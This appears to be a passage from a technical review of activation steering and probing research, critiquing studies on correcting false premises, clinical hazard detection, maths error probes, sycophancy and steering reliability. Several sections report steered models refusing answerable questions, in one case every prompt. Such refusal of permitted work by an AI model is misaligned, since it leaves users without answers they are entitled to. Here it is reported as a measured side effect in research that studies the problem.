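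The MMLU-Pro scores need more caution. They come from 233 questions, about one in fifty of the full set. Chen and colleagues give a margin of error of 1.8 points for Qwen, but the usual formula for 233 questions gives about three times that:

1.96 × √(0.776 × 0.224 / 233) = 0.054

The 16.6-point drop for CDS is too large to be chance, but the gains of one or two points for ITI and the instruction are not meaningful.

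Chen and colleagues also excluded any answer that ran past the length limit. None of the seven Qwen scores corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 233, so every run lost some questions, possibly different ones. If a method makes the model run past the limit on hard questions, those questions are excluded and the score rises. This may explain some of DPA's surprising gain of 9.1 points. The exclusions also make Llama's scores hard to interpret. CDS raised Llama's score by 12.6 points, although it lowered Qwen's by 16.6. Answers without the required closing phrase were assigned a random guess, and Llama's unsteered score is low enough that the test may partly measure whether its answers were complete and in the expected format.

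Chen and colleagues attribute Qwen's loss to a fixed direction that interferes with reasoning in more capable models. A simpler explanation is that exam questions come with instructions and worked examples, and d points away from prompts that contain instructions. Either way, CDS steers the model on every prompt, so the loss would also occur on ordinary questions that contain no false claim.

### What steering does to true claims

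Chen and colleagues did not test either method on true claims, which is a serious omission because of how CDS works. Both prompts in each pair contain the same false premise, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what they have in common, including any sign that the premise is false. This leaves the difference between correcting and complying. Nothing in the procedure makes the steering weaker when the premise is true.

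In one sample reply, Qwen was asked to summarize a lecture that Elon Musk supposedly gave at Tsinghua University in 2026, and CDS made it state flatly that the lecture did not occur. The premise was false, so the reply counts as a correction, but a model trained before 2026 has no information about that year's events. It could deny a real lecture from 2026 just as confidently.

Studies of sycophancy have tested whether similar methods also reduce agreement with true claims, with mixed results. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) asks models about both sides of each topic and steers them with a difference-of-means direction. Agreement with true statements about hard facts fell by 20%, while agreement with false ones was already close to zero. On opinions with two defensible sides, agreement fell by 92% for one side and 75% for the other. The paper concludes that the direction encodes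 general disagreement, which an evaluation using only false claims would have missed.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) is more encouraging. It steered a Qwen model along several directions and asked it about eight true and eight false claims. With a difference-of-means direction, or with directions taken from a "skeptic" or a "judge" persona, all 16 replies contained the right fact, as they did without steering. An AI reviewer checked only for the right fact, so a reply could open with "I must respectfully disagree" and still pass. Sixteen claims are also too few to detect a modest rise in false objections.

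Steering that stops a model from abandoning right answers can also stop it from fixing wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) takes the average activation of replies that kept a right answer after a user's challenge, subtracts the average of those that abandoned one, and adds the result to the model's activations. In Qwen3-4B, this reduced the rate of abandoning right answers from 6.1% to 0.0%, but the rate of fixing wrong answers fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. The direction apparently controlled whether the model changed its answer at all. In OLMo-2 7B, the method did no better than steering with a random direction.

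### Steering along the recognition direction

Du and Hu's recognition direction is built from a contrast that CDS lacks. It separates impossible maths and code prompts from answerable ones, so it depends on whether the problem is sound. They steered four models along this direction during generation, at strengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40 times the usual spread of activations along it.

They added the direction to answerable prompts, which should make a model say wrongly that the prompt has no valid answer. They also subtracted it from impossible prompts, which should make a model that had noticed the problem answer anyway. They counted only prompts where the unsteered model had not already given the reply that steering was meant to produce. The effect is the share of these replies that changed, minus the share that changed under a random direction of the same strength. Mistral-7B, for example,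 had noticed the problem in 27 impossible code prompts. Subtracting the direction made it answer 12 more of them than the random direction did, an effect of 44.4 percentage points.

| Model | Maths, direction added | Maths, direction subtracted | Code, direction added | Code, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 37.9 | 35.4 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.7 | 47.6 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
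| Qwen3-14B | 7.0 | 21.4 | 37.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 41.7 | 22.4 | 23.5 |

These are percentage points at the best of the four steering strengths, so they slightly overstate the effect. They are still good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, because steering by the same amount in a random direction had a much smaller effect. Only Mistral passed 30 points in all four tests.

As strength increased, the effect grew in some cases and rose then collapsed in others. When Du and Hu added the direction to Mistral on answerable code prompts, the effect was 2.1 points at the two lowest strengths, then 12.5, then 35.4. For Qwen3-14B on the same kind of prompt, it went from 4.3 to 23.9 to 37.0 and then to 0, because 85% of the replies at the highest strength were garbled. A random direction of that strength garbled 94%, so the collapse was mostly due to the strength itself. Du and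 Hu suggest that steering works when a model can tolerate the strength needed to change its behaviour. They formed this explanation after seeing the results, which came from only four models.

On maths, neither adding nor subtracting the recognition direction successfully steered Qwen3-14B, although the direction separated impossible prompts from answerable ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.988). How well a direction detects impossible prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well it steers. On questions whose answers were missing from a passage, adding the direction had an effect of only 4 to 24 points. Subtracting it could not be tested, because the unsteered models had each declined at most four of these questions.

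In the two main tests, steering either creates false objections or removes justified ones. Correcting a model would instead mean adding the direction to impossible prompts that it wrongly answers. Du and Hu measured this only in a coarser experiment on 16 models, which scored replies by matching patterns of words. At the best steering strength, the share of impossible prompts that the models answered fell by an average of 13 percentage points for maths, 9 for code and 0.4 for missing answers. These figures do not subtract the effect of a random direction.

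An earlier version of the experiment, on eight models, also measured how often steering made models refuse answerable questions. The table shows the maths results for three of those models, again in points above steering with a random direction.

| Model | Strength | Extra refusals, impossible prompts | Extra refusals, answerable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 25 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 45 | 29 |
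| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 26 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 86 | 81 |
| Qwen 14B | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen 14B | 30 | 100 | 100 |

Gentle steering made Mistral and Llama refuse about a quarter more of the impossible prompts, with almost no extra refusals on the answerable ones. Stronger steering raised refusals on answerable prompts by 29 percentage points for Mistral and 81 for Llama, and it made Qwen 14B refuse every prompt. Du and Hu later replaced the keyword detector behind these numbers because it sometimes counted a normal answer with an irrelevant caveat as a refusal, so the exact values are unreliable. A true-premise control is meant to detect this pattern, which suggests that the usable range of steering strengths is narrow. Du and Hu tested detection on false-premise questions from FalseQA but did not steer a model on them.

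### A "detector core" in OLMo-2 7B

One experiment does steer a model on false premises and compares a source prompt that has a false premise with one that has a true premise. For *Squish and Release*, Oh and Attie (2026) wrote 500 chains of prompts for OLMo-2 7B, each built on one false claim, such as that randomised trials are the only valid basis for causal conclusions. The tasks become more demanding within a chain. The second prompt assumes the claim in a piece of professional work, the fourth defends it against a challenge, and the fifth asks for formal litigation documents that treat it as settled. Each chain also has a first prompt that asks about the claim directly, but Oh and Attie did not show it to the model.

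Oh and Attie used a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a source prompt, saved the last token's activations at the top eight layers (24 to 31), which they call a "detector core", and put them in place of the activations at the fifth prompt. A core taken from the false-premise versions of two second prompts, on epidemiology and antitrust law, "released" 227 of the 500 chains (45.4%), meaning that the model no longer fully accepted the claim. A core from the true-premise versions of the same prompts released none. They conclude that the core encodes the falseness of the premise.

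The contrast has a less interesting explanation. At the last layer, the activation at the final token determines the model's scores for the next word. If the patch replaces that activation completely, as Oh and Attie describe, the reply to the fifth prompt will begin the same way as the reply to the source prompt. They chose the two chains because the model objected strongly in them, so the false core would make the reply begin as an objection, while the true core would make it begin as an ordinary, compliant document. The false core would then release many chains and the true core none, even if neither contained information about truth. This would also explain why patching layers 0 to 23 never worked, since the later layers would read the fifth prompt again and overwrite the change.

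The best-performing core supports this reading. Oh and Attie took it from a prompt that ordered an attack on civilians in violation of the Geneva Conventions, where the problem is harm rather than a false fact. This core released 76.6% of the chains, far more than the false-premise core. In a smaller test of 50 chains, cores from prompts that broke only a procedural rule, such as one on auditor independence, released none. The cores therefore seem to carry refusal, which Du and Hu found to be nearly unrelated to recognizing impossible questions.

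"Released" includes replies that most users would count as failures. Oh and Attie graded each reply by hand as an objection, a partial objection that hedges but still writes the document, or full acceptance. They call partial objections failures but count them as released. Of the 383 chains released by the war-crimes core, 320 were partial objections and 63 went from compliance to a full objection.

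The results also do not show that the patch restored knowledge that pressure had suppressed. The model objected to the false claim at the second prompt in only 52 of the 500 chains, so it had never objected in at least 175 of the 227 chains released by the false-premise core. Without the direct question, there is no evidence that it knew those claims were false.

Some of the figures also conflict. A core taken from the second prompts of the same two chains released 62% of the 500 chains in one experiment and 45.4% in another, with no explanation for the difference. The unpatched model resisted the fifth prompt in 37 chains according to one analysis and in 0 according to another, while the stated compliance rate of 99.8% implies 1.

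Oh and Attie patched activations only into chains built on false claims. Patching in the true-premise core therefore tests whether the source of the activations matters, but not how a patch affects a request with a true premise. They wrote a true version of each claim, but report no run in which they patched the false-premise core into a chain built on a true one. If the core makes the model object there too, it produces objections whether or not the premise is false, and cannot help a model tell which premises to object to.

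## Cases where a readable signal does not yield a fix

Steering restored only some corrections of false premises, possibly because the internal signal is weak, as Wagner found with questions from Reddit. In other tasks, researchers have found much stronger signals and still repaired few of the errors. Those studies did not aim to test false premises, so their relevance depends on how closely each task resembles handling one.

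### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues gave language models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the 144 cases that physicians had judged hazardous. A linear probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

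The researchers compared four ways of turning such internal information into better answers:

- Concept steering used a second model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. They overwrote the values of the 20 concepts most closely tied to each type of hazard.
- Sparse-autoencoder steering split Qwen's activations into many features and set the 20 most associated with hazards to their average level in the cases Qwen had caught, or to twice that level.
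- Activation patching, as they use the term, took Qwen's average activation over the hazards it caught, subtracted the average over those it missed, and added the resulting direction at layer 22. Most researchers would call this steering, since it replaces nothing.
- The "truthfulness separator vector" is the same kind of difference, computed and added at layer 23.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
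|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Concept steering, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, either level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
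| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The concept-steering rows cover only the cases that a physician wrote for the study. At strength 1, neither patching nor the separator vector did better than a random push. The best result, with 19 corrections and 4 losses, left three-quarters of the misses uncorrected, and the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at the same strength. They also computed the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which may have inflated the result. They report steering results only for the hazards, so it is unclear how often the steered model raised false alarms on the 256 harmless cases. Studies that steer only on false premises have the same limitation.

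Changing the sparse autoencoder's features had exactly zero effect, which is suspicious because changing random features had none either. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the change. But a change too small to matter or a bug in the code would give the same result, and they don't report testing the method on a behaviour known to respond to steering. They also trained the autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens.

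The signal may be less impressive than 0.982 suggests. The probe already scored 0.964 at the earliest layer, where activations still mostly reflect individual words. The cases also came from two sources. A physician wrote 200 of them, 132 with hazards, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme, only 12 with hazards. A detector that recognised only the source would score

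0.5 + (132/144 − 68/256) / 2 = 0.83

The number of misses is also uncertain. The researchers looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" in each reply, and when they refined the list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%. At least 40 of the 79 misses may therefore have been adequate warnings that were worded differently, and some "corrections" may have changed only the wording.

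Missing a hazard resembles accommodating a false premise because the model replies without raising the problem. But the prompt told Qwen to look for hazards, while most people who ask a question with a false premise do not ask the model to check it. Telling models to check has often helped with false premises, so the errors that remain in the hazard experiment may be harder to fix.

### Wrong solutions that the model rates highly

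In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026; not the FAITH team) studied maths problems that models solve in written steps. They trained a probe on the last token of 100 complete solutions and tested it on 200 other problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe predicted which solutions were wrong with an AUROC of 0.953. The model's stated confidence scored 0.674, because its ratings averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Probes on some other models were weaker, with cross-validated AUROCs of 0.669 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.762 for Qwen2.5-14B.

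They then tried four ways of using the signal. The first removes the probe's direction from the activation while the model writes:

h' = h − α(h·w)w

where w is the probe's direction, scaled to a length of 1. If the activation has a component of 3 along w, α = 1 reduces it to 0, α = 2 reverses it to −3, and α = 8 pushes it to −21. Accuracy in the 3B model rose from 53% to at most 56% and fell to 47% at α = 8. The 7B model gained at most 4 points.

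In the second test, the model wrote several solutions to each problem and the probe picked the one that looked least wrong. With 12 solutions from the 3B model, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 was right for 88% of the problems.

This result raises doubts about the signal itself, since a probe that separates right solutions from wrong ones should be useful for choosing among attempts. A probe that mostly detects hard problems would score highly across 200 different problems but could not help choose among 12 attempts at the same one. Yuan, Su and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In the 3B model, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, so the probe detects something beyond difficulty. In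 the 14B model the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.50 and 0.45.

In the third test, the models revised their solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points in both models. Revising only the wrong solutions, which requires the answer key, raised it by 1 point, so even a perfect detector would have gained very little from this kind of revision.

The fourth test blended activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal blend reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 0% and made its text incoherent. The researchers conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

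The blending test only weakly supports that conclusion. An activation from one text may not fit another, in which case inserting it would cause damage whether or not the error signal matters. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but the reported percentages are consistent with as few as 15 runs, and the gain would then be two problems. The four tests show only that these interventions did not make use of the signal.

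The result applies only partly to false premises, because a model that fails a maths problem may not know the right answer, whereas the models in the FAITH experiments could state the correct year. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a closer case, in which the model builds on an earlier value that is wrong. It reports that replacing the wrong value cut the share of cases its probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise in proportion, so removing the signal does not necessarily correct the answer.

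### A value that is present but not used

In the third case, the prompt contains the right answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) assigned the word "apple" to one label and, after some filler text, "banana" to another. After more filler, they asked for the first label's value. In the version used for their main results, the filler repeated the competing word 12 times.

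With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of the questions correctly. In about 64% of its errors, it output another word from the list of about 50 candidates. On those errors, a probe at the last layer recovered the right word 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The probe's accuracy fell to 39.0% with 512 tokens of filler, and to 35.4% on a harder task in which the prompt gave the same label several values in turn and asked for the first.

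A probe at a middle layer recovered only 8.3%, so the right word became readable just before the model answered. The last-layer probe uses the same activation from which the model computes its word scores, but with different weights, learned from this task. Suppose the model scores "banana" 5.5, "apple" 4.0 and everything else below 1. The model answers "banana", but a probe that has learned to discount the most recent or most repeated word can still recover "apple".

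Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found evidence that models can make errors without discarding the relevant information. On errors by models late in training, a decoder given the whole final activation did no better than one given only the model's scores for the candidate words, so the information had apparently reached the output. They also warn that decoding the right answer on errors alone can't show that a model discarded information. With only two candidates, for example, the right answer on every error is the one the model didn't choose.

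Karim and colleagues repaired the errors by restating the true value in the prompt every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The method requires knowing the answer, and they do not report what happens when the restated value is irrelevant or wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that steering guided by a probe also repairs some errors in this task, and repairs more of them as training proceeds.

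The competing word, like the wrong year in a false-premise question, is nearby text that can displace the right answer. In the false-premise case, though, the right year is in the model's stored knowledge and not in the prompt. The equivalent repair would be to add the true year to the question, but a user who knew that year would not need the repair.

### Why reading and repairing come apart

A good probe can depend on numbers that have nothing to do with the property it detects. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is a signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise. The signal is 1 for false premises and 0 for sound ones, while the noise ranges from −5 to 5. Subtracting the second number from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). But the average activations of the two groups differ by (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the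 second number, which is unrelated to the premise.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)^(−1) Δ

Δ is the difference between the group averages, Σ describes how the numbers vary together within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that cancels more of the noise, as the probe in the example does, and a very large λ gives the plain difference of means. The directions were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

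In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, the best direction for detecting true answers or positive reviews had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but the best direction for steering was always closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as far as the difference of means did. This is one reason to distrust interventions that reuse a probe's weights, as two of the methods in the maths study did. It does not explain the hazard result, because Basu and colleagues steered along a difference of means.

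Later layers may also fail to respond to the detected direction, or respond in an unhelpful way. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) tested invented names, one of the four kinds of defective question. A direction separated invented names from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it made the model fabricate more. The paper attributes this to a mechanism that copies the name from the prompt into the answer and overwhelms the signal that the name is unknown. Across four models, the cosine between the detection direction and a refusal direction that did steer the model was only 0.12 to 0.20.

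Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on a held-out test. The refusal direction detects invented names only weakly, so this change needs to be tested on real but obscure names, which the model might also refuse to discuss.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports an even plainer failure. Steering seven models along a probe's direction for made-up answers corrected none of them.

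Steering can also break correct answers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examined medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts but got wrong in others. These errors resemble accommodation, since the model can reach the right answer under other conditions. Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. In the three versions examined in full, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers and broke more than it fixed.

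Erasing the direction associated with these errors fixed 131 answers and broke 177, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. Erasing random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with the computation the model needs to answer correctly. His probe was also much weaker than the others, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common class. Steering towards refusal worked in the same setup, so a bug in the code is unlikely to explain the loss.

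### Inputs that move the wrong way

The same steering direction can also have opposite effects on different inputs, which average results hide. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering directions from seven types of prompt. All seven moved behaviour the intended way on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the intended one.

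*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, describes similar findings by Tan and colleagues (2024) in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B. Their steering directions carried over best to new prompts when the model already showed the desired behaviour without steering. This is discouraging for false premises, because the model needs steering when it does not already correct the claim.

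Some of these reversals may come from the curvature of the model's response. If a push of size s changes a behaviour by roughly

slope × s + ½ × curvature × s²

then with a slope of 1 and a curvature of −4, a push of 0.1 raises the behaviour by 0.08, but a push of 1 lowers it by 1. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured curvature in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering along the most sharply curved directions reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions they tested, for 53% to 100% of inputs.

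Steering tends to work less well when the two groups of training examples are poorly separated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measured separation as the squared distance between the group averages divided by the total spread within the groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering worked. The study used only multiple-choice questions and did not test whether better separation causes better steering. Its result does not contradict Sadeghi and Becker's finding, because it compared difference-of-means directions across datasets, not different directions within one dataset. For real false-premise questions, where the probes separate the groups poorly, the correlation suggests that steering would be unreliable.

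### Steering after further training

Developers often train a model further after release, which could undo a fix. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this by building steering into the weights of five models. One edit made replies shorter by amplifying a "brevity" direction. The mean length fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. They measured how much of the effect survived as

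preservation = (original length − length after training) / (original length − steered length)

so 1 means that all of it survived and 0 that none did.

| Model | Original | Steered | After supervised fine-tuning | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 |
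| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 |

The average of 0.73 covers five models. The effect survived completely in the three Llama models and mostly or entirely disappeared in the other two. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on scores for its replies, the effect survived in all five. A second steered behaviour mostly reverted after supervised fine-tuning, although only about 0.1% of the training examples directly opposed it.

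Even where the behaviour reverted, training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights. It had instead changed the models in ways that bypassed the edit. Checking that an edit is still in the weights therefore does not show that it still works, and Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training.

Their method amplifies a direction already present in the activation, whereas Correction Direction Steering adds a fixed amount and has to run while the model writes. Nobody appears to have tested whether a correction direction computed before fine-tuning still works afterwards. Fine-tuning on examples that answer questions as asked might well push the model in the opposite direction.

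### Using a probe as an alarm

A probe that cannot repair an answer might still flag it for a check by a person, a search engine or a second prompt. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe to send suspected missed hazards to a human reviewer, but they did not test this.

Liu tested a version on medical questions. A probe trained to predict whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test set, slightly better than the best of five other measures taken from a single answer (0.569). When the system withheld the 40% of answers that the probe rated least likely to be correct, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points. These figures imply that nearly 60% of the roughly 510 withheld answers were right. Using a probe this weak to flag answers would lead to many unnecessary checks. Comparing ten sampled answers detected errors much better (0.804), but took ten times as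 much computation.

The model's ordinary output can also serve as a warning. *Detection Without Correction* found that output-based confidence measures outperformed probes in every model above 410 million parameters, though the probe could warn before the model wrote anything. False premises may be an exception, since Wagner found that models answered questions containing them about as confidently as sound questions.

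A warning signal can also determine when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, so that they would decline to answer instead of guessing. For questions where none of five sampled answers was right, they sorted the wrong answers by how often the model repeated the same error.

| Increase in declined answers, percentage points | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 3 12B |
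|---|---|---|---|
| Errors repeated in at most two samples | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Errors repeated in at least four samples | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Questions the model had answered correctly | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering mostly stopped errors the model was unsure of and had little effect on confident errors, which the model repeated consistently. If models repeat a false premise as consistently, the same steering would have little effect on it.

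Steering the models only on questions that a probe flagged reduced the loss of correct answers from 7 points to 2 in Llama and from 3 to 0.8 in Qwen, while keeping 65% and 84% of the benefit on uncertain errors. Before the experiment, the researchers had required the probe to keep at least 80% of the benefit while losing no more than half as many correct answers as steering on every question, and it met this standard only in Qwen. Flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about its first word met the standard in Llama but not in the other two models.

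How much an alarm helps depends on the check it triggers. In the maths experiments, asking the model to try again gained 1 point even when the alarm was perfect. A check has more information to use when the problem is a false premise, because the model may have the right fact stored. Wagner's probe triggered an instruction to look for errors. A system could also ask the model directly about the premise in a separate prompt and compare the two answers.
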